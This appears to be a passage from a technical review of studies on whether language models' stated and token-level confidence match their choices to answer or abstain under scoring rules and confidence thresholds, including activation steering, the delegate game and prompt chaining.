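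This conclusion depends on where the noise enters. If a model used one mistaken estimate of its chance of being right for both the rating and the choice, the mistake would predict the choice but be unrelated to correctness, which is the pattern Kumaran found. The test is good evidence that the rating and the choice share an influence unrelated to correctness, but it can't easily distinguish a separate "readiness to commit" from an ordinary error of judgment that affects both.

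The test is also less informative for reasoning models, because token probability is a poor reference for them. In four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compute both measures, the rating predicted correctness better than token probability did.

On either interpretation, agreement between a model's stated probability and its choice is weak evidence that the answer is right. If a model states 90% and also decides to answer, the same mistake may lie behind both, so they may not be separate reasons to trust the answer. In Kumaran's study, the ratings still did better than chance at identifying right answers, and every model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by 3 to 26 percentage points depending on the combination. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports that stated and token-level confidence each help predict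 abstention even after controlling for the other.

Kumaran found that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it answers, while RiskEval found that the two conflicted on most HLE questions at high penalties. Both findings can hold because the experiments measure different things. Kumaran's measure, AUROC, shows whether the answers a model withholds are the ones it rated lowest, wherever the model sets its cutoff, and Kumaran's prompts state no threshold. Suppose a model withholds only answers that it rates below 30%. Its ratings predict its choices perfectly, but at a stated threshold of 90% it still answers every question it rates between 30% and 90%, and RiskEval would count all of these as mismatches.

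### Stating rewards and principles in the prompt

Zong and colleagues tried to improve models' choices by changing only the prompt. Under the scoring rule stated in their I-CALM prompt, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. The model must also state its confidence, and it is given five general principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. If the model abstains, it must then give its best guess so the researchers can check whether that guess is right.

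Under these payoffs, answering earns 2q − 1 on average, which is more than 0.4 when q is above 0.7. The prompt therefore sets a threshold of 0.7 without stating it.

Adding the components one at a time made GPT-5 mini answer fewer PopQA questions and get a larger share of its answers right, as intended. With only the payoffs for right and wrong answers, it answered 84.8% of the questions, and 51.4% of its answers were right. Adding the reward for abstaining lowered coverage to 68.9% and raised accuracy to 58.2%. Adding the principles lowered coverage to 56.4% and raised accuracy to 64.5%.

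The additional abstentions were mostly on questions the model would have got wrong. With the full prompt, it abstained on 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. Zong and colleagues call the difference between these percentages abstention informedness. It was highest with the full prompt in 14 of 15 further combinations of model and dataset.

They also varied the payoffs, which makes their experiment a threshold sweep. If a wrong answer loses β points and "I don't know" earns γ, the threshold is (β + γ)/(1 + β). The table lists their GPT-5 mini results by threshold.

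| Points for right, wrong, "I don't know" | Threshold t | Coverage, payoffs only | Accuracy of answers, payoffs only | Coverage, with principles | Accuracy of answers, with principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0.2 | 0.2 | 76.7% | 55.1% | 66.0% | 59.2% |
| 1, 0, 0.4 | 0.4 | 76.4% | 54.9% | 67.7% | 58.6% |
| 1, 0, 0.6 | 0.6 | 73.5% | 56.3% | 62.5% | 61.1% |
| 1, −1, 0.2 | 0.6 | 68.8% | 58.4% | 58.9% | 63.3% |
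| 1, −1, 0.4 | 0.7 | 68.9% | 58.2% | 56.4% | 64.5% |
| 1, 0, 0.8 | 0.8 | 73.7% | 56.5% | 67.2% | 58.6% |
| 1, −1, 0.6 | 0.8 | 68.2% | 58.2% | 59.1% | 62.4% |
| 1, −1, 0.8 | 0.9 | 64.8% | 60.0% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.9 lowered coverage by only 12 points without the principles and by less than 6 with them. At thresholds of 0.7 and above, accuracy never reached the required level. At 0.9, 38% of the answers were wrong even with the full prompt. GPT-4o mini's coverage changed even less when the prompt gave only the payoffs, from 61.3% at t = 0.2 to 61.2% at t = 0.9.

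Some of the variation came from prompt features that should make no difference. The two payoff schemes with a threshold of 0.8 call for identical choices, but GPT-5 mini, when given the principles, answered 67.2% of the questions under one and 59.1% under the other. Multiplying all the payoffs by 10, 100 or 1,000 also leaves the threshold unchanged, yet coverage with the full prompt ranged from 50.9% to 58.3%.

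Extreme payoffs give the clearest evidence that the model wasn't applying the rule. Raising the loss for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 points raised the confidence needed to justify answering from 0.7 to 0.994, but the share of wrong answers stayed about the same (41.8% and 42.5%). When "I don't know" earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, the best policy was never to answer, but GPT-5 mini still answered 68% of the questions it could get right.

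Zong and colleagues conclude that the reward for abstaining influences choices far more than the penalty for errors does. This fits the results of RiskEval, which varied only the penalty. But the ordinary rewards in the table, from 0.2 to 0.8, had similar effects, so choices depended mostly on whether the prompt offered a reward at all.

The prompt changed the stated numbers as well as the choices, and the payoffs accounted for most of the improvement in GPT-5 mini's calibration. Removing the principles raised its calibration error over all questions only from 0.10 to 0.12, while removing the payoffs raised it to 0.17. Asking for a confidence affected the choices more than the payoffs affected the stated numbers. When the researchers stopped asking, coverage fell from 56% to 25%. Asking a model for a number to compare with its choices may therefore change those choices.

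The order of the response may also make the two signals look more consistent than they are. Under the full prompt, the model's confidence in its withheld guesses clustered around 0.3, while its confidence in the correct answers it gave was mostly between 0.8 and 1. But the model wrote "I don't know" before it rated its guess, so abstaining might itself have led it to state a low number. Kumaran's separate calls avoid this problem.

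Zong and colleagues also tested whether the model's choices or its stated confidences better identify which answers to withhold. They collected the confidences with a plainer prompt, without payoffs or principles, and kept the most confident answers until coverage matched that of the full prompt. They scored both methods by abstention informedness, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than abstaining at random.

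| Model and dataset | Choices under the full prompt | Cutoff on stated numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, PopQA | 0.444 | 0.482 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, PopQA | 0.380 | 0.328 |
| Llama 3 8B, PopQA | 0.490 | 0.275 |
| GPT-5 mini, SimpleQA-Verified | 0.108 | 0.225 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, SimpleQA-Verified | 0.092 | 0.084 |
| Llama 3 8B, SimpleQA-Verified | 0.273 | 0.061 |

For GPT-5 mini, a program using the model's stated probabilities would have chosen which answers to withhold more accurately than the model did. (The paper's appendix lists this model under the identifier for GPT-5.5, so it isn't entirely clear which one the researchers tested.) For Llama 3, the model's choices were much better than its stated probabilities on both datasets. The prompts differed, so some of this advantage may come from the payoffs and principles. Because the method sets coverage equal, the scores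 show only how well each signal picks the answers to withhold. A model that does this well may still answer far too often for its given threshold.

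## Choices, token probabilities and internal signals

A model's choices can also conflict with its token probabilities, but this kind of conflict may be harmless. To choose well at a stated threshold, a model needs a signal that ranks its answers from most to least likely to be right, and a cutoff in the right place on that signal, but the signal doesn't have to be calibrated.

### Good choices from miscalibrated probabilities

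Suppose a model's token-level confidence is too high on every question but still rises whenever the correctness probability q rises. If g(q) is the token-level confidence that goes with q, then

g(q) ≥ g(t) exactly when q ≥ t.

A model that compares its token-level confidence with g(t) therefore makes the same choices as one that compares q with t. The first model is behaviorally calibrated even though its token probabilities are miscalibrated. Four questions illustrate this at t = 0.6, scored on the error-penalty scale.

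| Question | Correctness probability q | Token-level confidence | Expected points for answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.85 | −0.25 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.70 | −0.75 |

The token-level confidence is too high by 0.27 on average. If the model compared this confidence directly with 0.6, it would answer all four questions and score 0 points overall. With a cutoff of 0.9, it answers A and B and scores 1 point, the highest possible total.

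The cutoff has to compensate for the distortion at every threshold. At t = 0.4, it must fall between 0.70 and 0.85 so that the model declines only D. At t = 0.8, it must fall between 0.94 and 0.98 so that the model answers only A. The argument also fails if the distortion varies by subject. If a token-level confidence of 0.94 corresponded to q = 0.7 on geography questions and q = 0.5 on chemistry questions, no single cutoff would work for both subjects.

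In the reverse case, the token probabilities are calibrated but the choices are bad. Suppose the token-level confidence equals q on all four questions, but the model answers whenever this confidence is above 0.2, whatever the stated threshold. At t = 0.6 the model again answers all four questions and scores zero.

Real token probabilities show part of this pattern. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice benchmarks. Most were clearly overconfident. The more accurate models weren't noticeably better calibrated, but they were better at discrimination, with AUROC rising from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, the least accurate, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate.

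Plaut and colleagues then used 20 questions with known answers to choose a cutoff, and a program withheld every answer below it. This raised scores substantially at error penalties of 1 and 2. Twenty questions are far too few to correct a range of probabilities, but they were enough to set one useful cutoff. The experiment shows that the token probabilities contained useful information, but the program rather than the models decided which answers to withhold.

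### Confidence and free abstention

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Dharshan Kumaran and four colleagues tested whether models use such signals when deciding for themselves. Their four-phase experiment used 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rewritten as multiple choice with four options. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. The prompts asked for a single number as the answer, with no written reasoning.

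In the first phase the models couldn't abstain, which gave a baseline measure of confidence. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right, and its raw token probabilities were much too high. The researchers corrected them with temperature scaling, using a separate set of 1,000 questions. GPT-4o needed a temperature of 4.1 to reach an expected calibration error of 0.046. That temperature turns a 98% to 2% split between two options into 72% to 28%. DeepSeek needed a temperature of 29.3.

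GPT-4o's rescaled confidence has an AUROC of 0.90 in the main article but 0.746 in the supplement. The lower figure is for the 1,000 questions from the main experiment, so it is the relevant one for judging GPT-4o's choices.

Temperature scaling can change how questions rank by confidence, although the four-question example assumes it doesn't. The researchers state that scaling leaves AUROC unchanged, but this is guaranteed only with two options. For example, if the top option has 88% on a question with one other option, and 89% on a question where three other options share the rest equally, a temperature of 4.1 turns the 88% into 62% and the 89% into 42%, which reverses their order. This may partly explain why rescaled confidence predicted abstention better than raw confidence did in all four models.

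The second phase added a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o chose it on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Its baseline confidence predicted these choices much better than question difficulty, the availability of relevant Wikipedia text or the wording of the question did. The researchers used a regression to estimate that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer and to abstain at a rescaled confidence of about 77%. The corresponding cutoffs were 74% for DeepSeek, 68% for Qwen and 38% for Gemma.

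GPT-4o's 77% cutoff is uncertain, because the published coefficients of a simpler regression, with confidence as the only predictor, give a cutoff of about 56%. In both regressions, the change from abstaining to answering was gradual. The prompt also warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. A model could therefore have abstained because it thought every option was wrong, even if it was sure which was the most plausible.

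GPT-4o's choices to answer or abstain matched its confidence more closely than its accuracy. It was right on 69.1% of the questions it answered, and would have been right on about 60% of those it declined, assuming it would have repeated its baseline answers. Its rescaled confidence had an AUROC of 0.746. A program using that confidence to choose the same number of questions should have been right on about 82% of them, assuming that the confidences of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

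### Steering Gemma's internal activations

Confidence can predict abstention without causing it. To test whether it is a cause, the researchers used activation steering in the third phase. This technique changes a model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They found 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining, and 25 on which it had little preference. They then subtracted the second group's average activations from the first group's to get a direction. Adding this direction to the activations while Gemma processed a new question should raise the model's confidence, and subtracting it should lower confidence.

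On 500 other questions, the abstention rate was about 28% without steering, 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence.

Steering moved Gemma's cutoff a long way but changed its accuracy much less. Gemma was right on 59.2% of the questions it answered at the most cautious setting and 53.7% at the least cautious. If steering left its answers otherwise unchanged, the additional answers at the least cautious setting were right about 51% of the time, not much worse than the 59.2% at the most cautious.

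The researchers attribute 67.1% of the steering effect to shifted confidence and 26.2% to a change in the rule that links confidence to abstention. These shares are rough, because the remaining direct effect would bring the total above 100%. The researchers measure the confidence shift as the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the abstention option's probability. But Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the abstention option had the highest probability. The confidence measure therefore includes much of the outcome it is supposed to explain.

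The steering direction has a similar weakness, because the researchers selected questions by the gap in probability between the best answer and the abstention option. These options had average probabilities of 0.64 and 0.12 in the high-confidence group, and 0.29 and 0.27 in the low-confidence group. The groups differed in both probabilities, though more in the answer's, so the direction probably reflects both. The experiment is strong evidence that an internal direction can control abstention, but weaker evidence that this direction represents how likely the answer is to be right.

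### Instructed thresholds from 0 to 100

In the fourth phase, the prompt instructed the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a threshold, which varied from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They had to judge their confidence without writing it down. To abstain, they asked an all-knowing model for advice, which may have led them to abstain more often than a plain "I don't know" option would have.

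All four models abstained more as the threshold rose and less on questions where their baseline confidence was higher. For GPT-4o, the two effects were about equally strong. In RiskEval, by contrast, ten models hardly responded to a rising error penalty, though its prompt never stated the threshold.

To see whether the models applied the right cutoff, the researchers estimated the threshold at which each model was equally likely to answer and to abstain. Leaving aside a term for question difficulty, this threshold is

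shift + scale × rescaled confidence,

with thresholds and confidence in percent. If rescaled confidence matches q, a behaviorally calibrated model has a shift of 0 and a scale of 1. It also switches sharply from answering to abstaining, which means that its policy temperature, a measure of how gradual the switch is, is 0.

| Model | Shift | Scale | Policy temperature | Even-odds threshold at 80% confidence, as published | Same, for a question of average difficulty |
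|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −97.6 | 1.80 | 31.0 | 46% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | +1.0 | 0.66 | 16.6 | 54% | 62% |
| DeepSeek 671B | −8.5 | 1.05 | 39.3 | 76% | 96% |
| Qwen 80B | −52.3 | 1.49 | 29.3 | 67% | 70% |

The last column applies the researchers' formula and coefficients with the difficulty term included. Their published thresholds leave this term out, so they apply only to questions that GPT-4o got wrong in all 20 trial runs. The omission matters most for DeepSeek. On a question of average difficulty, DeepSeek with 80% confidence was slightly more likely to answer than to abstain at a threshold of 90%, although the researchers call its choices nearly perfectly calibrated because its scale is close to 1 and its shift is small.

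GPT-4o, by contrast, abstained too often. At 80% confidence and a threshold of 60%, it should always answer, but the fitted model gives it a 63% chance of abstaining. When its confidence was below about 54%, it was more likely to abstain than to answer even at a threshold of 0, where it should always answer. Gemma and Qwen were also too cautious at 80% confidence, though less so than GPT-4o.

These choices changed with the threshold but were not calibrated to it. GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered rose by only about 1.1 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the threshold. Starting from its baseline accuracy of 63.7%, it would reach about 74% at a threshold of 90%. Its true starting point was probably somewhat higher, since it abstained on some questions even at low thresholds, but it would have needed to start at about 80% to meet the 90% requirement. A model can therefore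 abstain too often at moderate thresholds and still give too many wrong answers at high ones.

Some of the apparent imprecision may come from the measurement. The researchers took confidence from the first phase, which only approximates whatever signal the models used later. Noise in a predictor weakens its estimated effect, so it could help explain Gemma's low scale of 0.66, but not GPT-4o's scale of 1.80. At that scale, one extra point of confidence had as much effect as lowering the threshold by 1.8 points.

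Gemma's results also depend heavily on the prompt. With the wording that the other models received, Gemma abstained on less than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%, and on only about a third above that. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases that kept the instruction's meaning. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%, and the researchers used the one that produced the most abstention at that threshold. Gemma's figures therefore show its behavior under a prompt selected for high abstention. An evaluator who had tried only the original prompt would have concluded that Gemma ignored the threshold.

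The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. Their finding that confidence predicts abstention in every model therefore applies only to models that abstained often enough to analyze. The four models they kept date from 2024 or 2025, and none wrote out any reasoning. It is not yet known whether the results would hold for newer reasoning models or for questions without answer options.

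### Reported confidence and the activations behind it

In the first phase, the researchers also asked each model, in a separate call, to rate its confidence on a ten-step verbal scale. Across the four models, these ratings correlated with rescaled token-level confidence at only 0.32 to 0.43. They were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.53 to 0.60) than token-level confidence was (0.63 to 0.75).

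Even so, token-level confidence and reported confidence each helped predict abstention independently, and they contributed about equally in the free-abstention phase. With stated thresholds, token-level confidence added more for GPT-4o, while reported confidence added more for Gemma and almost nothing for DeepSeek.

One possible explanation is that reported confidence and token-level confidence each partly reflect the same internal state. The researchers tested this by trying to predict both measures from Gemma's activations at the last token before its answer. The activations accounted for 39% of the variation in reported confidence and 58% of the variation in rescaled token-level confidence. When the researchers already had the activations, neither measure helped them predict the other.

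Gemma's activations before the answer also contained information about abstention that neither confidence measure captured. After the researchers removed what the two measures could predict, what remained still predicted whether Gemma would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.77. The activations were much worse at predicting whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.59 at best. This correctness signal did not improve predictions of abstention beyond what the two confidence measures achieved.

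Finding a signal at one point in a model doesn't prove that the model uses it there. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), steering changed stated confidence when applied at the last token of the answer, but not at the last token before the answer. This suggests that stated confidence depends on an evaluation of the finished answer, and not directly on the signals that produced it, which would help explain why stated and token-level confidence often differ. The evaluation may still be connected to abstention, since Kumaran shifted Gemma 4's abstention by steering along a direction specific to stated confidence.

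### The delegate game

A model's choices can also reveal its confidence when the prompt doesn't mention confidence. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted a method from research on animals, which can't report how sure they are but can decline a difficult test. In his delegate game, a model tries to maximize its team's correct answers by either answering each question or passing it to a teammate. Before the game, the model sees 50 earlier questions and whether the teammate answered each one correctly.

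The teammate's accuracy acts as a confidence threshold. If the teammate is right with probability a on every question, the game has the same average payoffs as the abstention-reward scale with t = a. But the model has to work out the threshold from the examples.

Ackerman tested 17 models on science questions from GPQA and factual questions from SimpleQA, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form. He recorded the models' answers without a teammate, then measured how well these baseline results predicted which questions the models would answer in the game, after controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length.

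Many models answered more of the questions they had got right earlier, but the relationship was weak, with a partial correlation of at most 0.3. This is partly because even a good estimate of q can't predict every right or wrong answer. Ackerman therefore also used output entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more options. This measure was more strongly related to the models' choices, with a partial correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. Entropy is a better test of whether a model uses its uncertainty, but a high correlation doesn't mean that the model's choices are correct.

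Most of the models played the game badly. A team can always match its better member if the model answers every question or delegates every question. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat this policy on any question set, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In the large majority of cases, the team did substantially worse than its better member alone.

Ackerman suggests several reasons. Some models were reluctant to delegate even when the teammate had got every earlier question right, and OpenAI's models were biased towards answering in all but one of their tests. Models also changed nearly 30% of the answers they chose to give, so their confidence in the game may have differed from their baseline. Other models relied on misleading cues. For example, several delegated more often when a question asked for a number, although they had done better than average on such questions.

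He also asked models how confident they were that they would get each question right, and compared these self-reports with their choices in the game. In most cases, the choices were more strongly related to output entropy than the self-reports were. The self-reports were more strongly related to outward signs of difficulty, including the models' estimates of how many college-educated people would know the answer. This suggests that models based their stated confidence partly on how hard a question looks in general, and less on their own uncertainty. The models stated their confidence before answering, so the finding may not apply to ratings of a finished answer.

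A simpler game without a teammate gave broadly similar results. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and passing earned 0, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 0.5. In this version, the models' choices depended more on how hard the questions seemed for people. Liu and colleagues list Ackerman's study among those that found signs of self-monitoring in language models, but they also cite several studies that found models' confidence judgments far from effective.

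Such results also have a more mechanical explanation. When "delegate" or "abstain" is one of the options, the model divides probability between it and the answers. Suppose the abstention option always receives 30% of the probability, whatever the question, and the answers share the other 70%. A model that picks the most probable option will answer if its top answer gets half of that 70% (35% overall), but abstain if it gets only 40% of it (28% overall). Abstention would then depend on confidence even though the model never assessed whether it was likely to be right.

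This mechanism could account for some of the link between confidence and abstention in both Ackerman's game and the four-phase experiment. As a check, Ackerman had several models choose only between answering and delegating, and asked for the answer in a later step. Output entropy still generally predicted their choices, but less strongly, so direct competition between options can't fully explain the game's results. Kumaran and his colleagues offered abstention alongside the answers in every phase that allowed it, so their experiment has no equivalent check. The mechanism wouldn't prevent behavioral calibration, provided that the probability of the abstention option rose by the right amount as the stated threshold increased.

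## Telling miscalibration apart from failure to follow the rule

A wrong answer at a threshold of 0.9 doesn't show why the model gave it. To choose well, a model has to form an answer, estimate the chance that it's right, turn the scoring rule into a cutoff, and answer only if the estimate is above the cutoff. A language model need not do these steps separately, but any one of them can fail while the others work. Suppose a prompt with t = 0.9 asks when a little-known bridge opened, and the model answers 1931 when the correct year is 1913.

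| Faulty step | Model's estimate | Cutoff it uses | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming the answer | 95% for 1913 | 0.9 | It writes 1931 instead of the answer it assessed |
| Estimating | 95% for 1931, which really has a 60% chance | 0.9 | It answers, as the rule requires given its estimate |
| Finding the cutoff | 60% for 1931 | 0.5 | It answers, because 60% is above 0.5 |
| Acting | 60% for 1931 | 0.9 | It answers anyway |

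The user sees the same four digits in every case. A faultless model could produce them too, since an answer with a 92% chance of being right is wrong 8% of the time.

Only poor confidence estimates count as miscalibration. A model that uses the wrong threshold, or ignores the right one, is failing to follow the rule. Better estimates won't fix that failure. A program that enforces the threshold can, but it won't help if the estimates are poor.

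A low score doesn't show whether a model is miscalibrated or failing to follow the rule. All 12 small open models that Moon tested averaged below zero at t = 0.75, between −1.08 and −0.23 points per question. But when instructed never to abstain, they got only 35% to 61% of the questions right. A model that knows so little will lose points if it answers freely, whichever problem is the cause.

### Separating the steps

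In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which steps fail. They tested six 2024 models on multiple-choice questions from MedQA (medical licensing exams), MMLU (a broad test of academic subjects) and GPQA. In their "risk-informing" prompt, they listed the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, told the model to score as high as possible, and let it refuse by writing "N".

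The prompt didn't state a confidence threshold, but one follows from the payoffs. If a right answer earns R points, a wrong one loses P and a refusal earns 0, answering is worthwhile when confidence is above P/(R + P). Payoffs of (1, −8) and (1, −4) therefore require 89% and 80% confidence, while (4, −1) and (8, −1) require only 20% and 11%. Each question had four options, so even a blind guess is worth making at the two lower thresholds.

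The table shows average scores for the six models. Getting everything right scores 1, and refusing everything scores 0.

| Prompt | MedQA (1, −8) | MMLU (1, −8) | GPQA (1, −8) | MedQA (8, −1) | MMLU (8, −1) | GPQA (8, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payoffs, no refusal option | −0.619 | −0.412 | −3.661 | 0.797 | 0.821 | 0.410 |
| Risk-informing | −0.573 | −0.361 | −3.471 | 0.793 | 0.818 | 0.400 |
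| Steps listed in one prompt | −0.600 | −0.389 | −3.434 | 0.795 | 0.817 | 0.392 |
| Steps in separate calls | −0.162 | 0.012 | −1.312 | 0.762 | 0.800 | 0.364 |

Announcing the payoffs made little difference, and miscalibration can't be the whole explanation. In one extra test on GPQA, a right answer earned 0 and a wrong one lost 1, so the models could gain nothing by answering, however likely they were to be right. Even an overconfident model would have had no reason to answer, although a completely certain one would have been indifferent. Yet the models refused only 6% to 42% of the questions. When a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one lost nothing, they could gain nothing by refusing, but they still refused some questions.

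Wu, Tam and colleagues suspected that the models could reason about payoffs, but not while also answering a question. They tested this with a gamble that required no knowledge, a choice among four boxes, in 100 wordings. When a win scored 0 and a loss scored −1, the models now refused 93% to 99% of the time. When gambling was worthwhile, the improvement was less consistent, with six of nine refusal rates moving closer to the ideal of zero.

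The researchers then tried two ways of separating the steps. Listing them in a single prompt rarely helped, but putting them in separate calls (prompt chaining) helped much more when wrong answers were heavily penalized. In the first call the model answered the question, in the second it rated the chance that the answer was right, and in the third it used that rating and the payoffs to decide whether to give the answer or abstain.

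Chaining also made the models calculate expected values far more often. In one sampled response without such a calculation, a model was 95% confident but refused at (1, −8) because the possible loss seemed too large. Answering would have earned 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points on average.

Part of the gain came from better choices about which questions to refuse. GPT-4o's score on MMLU at (1, −8) rose from −0.076 with the risk-informing prompt to 0.327 with chaining, while refusing more questions at random could have raised it to zero at most. The GPQA average is weaker evidence, because refusing 64% of the questions at random would have raised the score without payoffs as much as chaining did.

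GPT-4o's GPQA results also show a bad confidence estimate becoming visible once the model uses the payoffs. With chaining, it scored −0.054 at (1, −8) but −1.115 at (1, −4). Errors lose fewer points at (1, −4), so to score lower there it must have answered many more questions. A model that applied the rule correctly would do this if it usually stated a confidence between 80% and 89%. But GPT-4o was right on only about half of the GPQA questions, so those estimates would have been much too high.

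Better confidence estimates also helped. When the call that rated confidence received only the answer's letter, not the reasoning behind it, calibration error fell and the final score improved in 10 of 12 comparisons on MMLU.

Reasoning models needed the separation too. At (1, −8) on GPQA, chaining raised o3-mini's score from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.41 to −0.23, but both would still have scored higher by refusing every question. Chaining lowered scores at (4, −1) and (8, −1) because the models kept refusing questions worth guessing on. Wu, Tam and colleagues recommend removing the refusal option in such cases, which would raise the score, but the model would no longer be choosing whether to answer.

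In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the right option from ten-option mathematics questions that a model had answered correctly in every earlier run. Every remaining option was wrong, so the model should have abstained. Even when the prompt said to abstain if no option was valid, GPT-5 picked a wrong option on 10.2% of these questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4%.

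In six other models, the size of the penalty hardly mattered. GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option on 12.8% to 13.2% of the questions whether an error lost 0.5, 1 or 2 points. Without the explicit instruction about invalid options, its rate was 23.5%. But if a right answer earned 4 points throughout, these penalties correspond to confidence thresholds for answering of only 11%, 20% and 33%, a narrow range. The experiment also can't show whether the models believed the option they picked or chose it as the least bad one.

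### Belief and willingness to answer

The problem of inferring a belief from a choice is older than language models. In 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey discussed measuring a person's degree of belief by the lowest odds at which they would accept a bet. He thought the method basically sound but inexact, because extra money matters less to people the more they have, and some people are especially eager or reluctant to bet.

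The distortion can be large. Suppose a person values x points at √x and is 80% sure of an answer. If abstaining earns t points, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, they will answer only when √t is below 0.8, or t is below 0.64. Their choices therefore imply 64% confidence, even though they are 80% sure and understand the rule.

Later experimenters avoided this problem by making both options gambles for the same prize. If abstaining gives a person a chance t of winning the full point, they should answer when their confidence is above t, however they feel about risk. Ackerman's delegate game has this form, since the team gets one point or nothing whether the model or its teammate answers.

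A language model doesn't spend its points, so it probably doesn't have an attitude to risk in the same sense. But training can give it a habit of answering or declining, which distorts its choices in a similar way. Turning both options into gambles doesn't remove such a habit, since some of the models Ackerman tested were reluctant to delegate even to a perfect teammate.

A model's choices alone don't show whether its confidence estimates are miscalibrated or it is using a cutoff other than the stated threshold. Suppose one model overestimates every chance of being right by 20 percentage points and applies the stated threshold, t, exactly. Another estimates every chance correctly but uses a cutoff 20 points below t. Both answer whenever the true chance of being right, q, is at least t − 0.2, so they make the same choices at every threshold.

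Comparing a model's choices with a separate confidence measure helps tell miscalibration apart from failure to follow the rule only if the model relies on what the researchers measured. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* acknowledges that a model's true internal probability might fit its choices better than its stated number does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes GPT-4o's caution as "consistent with treating errors as costlier than unnecessary abstentions". But GPT-4o would have been just as cautious without any aversion to errors if its own confidence estimates were lower than the rescaled token probabilities the researchers used.

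But low estimates can't explain all of that caution. Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. When one of four options is right, the most likely option has at least a 25% chance, so no coherent estimate would justify abstaining. The offer of an all-knowing adviser may have made abstaining attractive at any threshold.

People's attitudes to risk are hard to isolate. *UtilityBench* (2026), a test of decisions in which some errors are worse than others, cites cross-cultural research that distinguishes how risky people think an option is from how they feel about that risk. A language model's choices can depend more on the prompt's wording than on either. In one task in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused to choose on 89% of calls when the prompt listed the gamble first, but on 1% when it listed the certain option first.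 A stable attitude to risk wouldn't depend on the order of the options. However, refusing to take part in a task is different from abstaining on a factual question. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 also never refused.

### Why the studies seem to conflict

RiskEval found that models barely responded to rising penalties, while two other studies found that models abstained more as the threshold rose. The experiments differed in several ways at once. The table also includes Moon's study and the I-CALM experiment by Zong and colleagues.

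| Study | How the prompt gave the stakes | Questions and replies | Models | Abstention as the stakes rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (RiskEval) | Error penalty, no threshold | Expert science and school mathematics; answer plus a stated confidence | Ten, some with reasoning | Almost unchanged |
| Kalai and colleagues | Credit for abstaining, with the threshold | SimpleQA; short answers | Four frontier reasoning models | Rose in all cases but one |
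| *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* | Percentage threshold, no points | SimpleQA with four options; prompt asked for one digit | Four, three of them with no room for written reasoning | Rose in all four |
| Zong and colleagues | Payoffs, no threshold | PopQA; short answers plus a stated confidence | GPT-5 mini | Rose slightly |
| Moon | Credit for abstaining, with the threshold | TriviaQA and PopQA; short answers | 12 versions of small open models | Fell slightly on average |

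Moon's study used the same template as Kalai and colleagues, which helps to separate the effect of the wording from that of the model. The frontier models had abstained more at t = 0.9 than at 0.75, but the final versions of Moon's four small models showed no detectable increase on 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified. Since the wording was the same and the questions were similar, the difference most likely comes from the models. But 200 questions are too few to rule out a small increase in abstention.

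The difference between penalizing wrong answers and giving credit for abstaining is a less convincing explanation. Kalai and colleagues found similar performance with both in a small check, but their example of the penalty wording also states the threshold ("abstain if <50% likely to be correct"). The check therefore can't show what happens when a model has to work out the threshold itself, as it did in RiskEval. The gambling test by Wu, Tam and colleagues suggests that models can do this calculation but often skip it when they also have to answer a question.

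RiskEval's prompts may also have encouraged models to answer. Both versions include the instruction "Provide your best answer in your own words" and a request for the model's confidence, even the version with an instruction to abstain when unsure. In I-CALM, just asking for a confidence made GPT-5 mini answer far more often. Running RiskEval without these requests would test this explanation.

Moon shows that a single line of the prompt can make models abstain much more often without making them follow the threshold. Adding "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate at t = 0.75 from 20% to 91%. But with that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase in t lowered the rate by 5.5 points.

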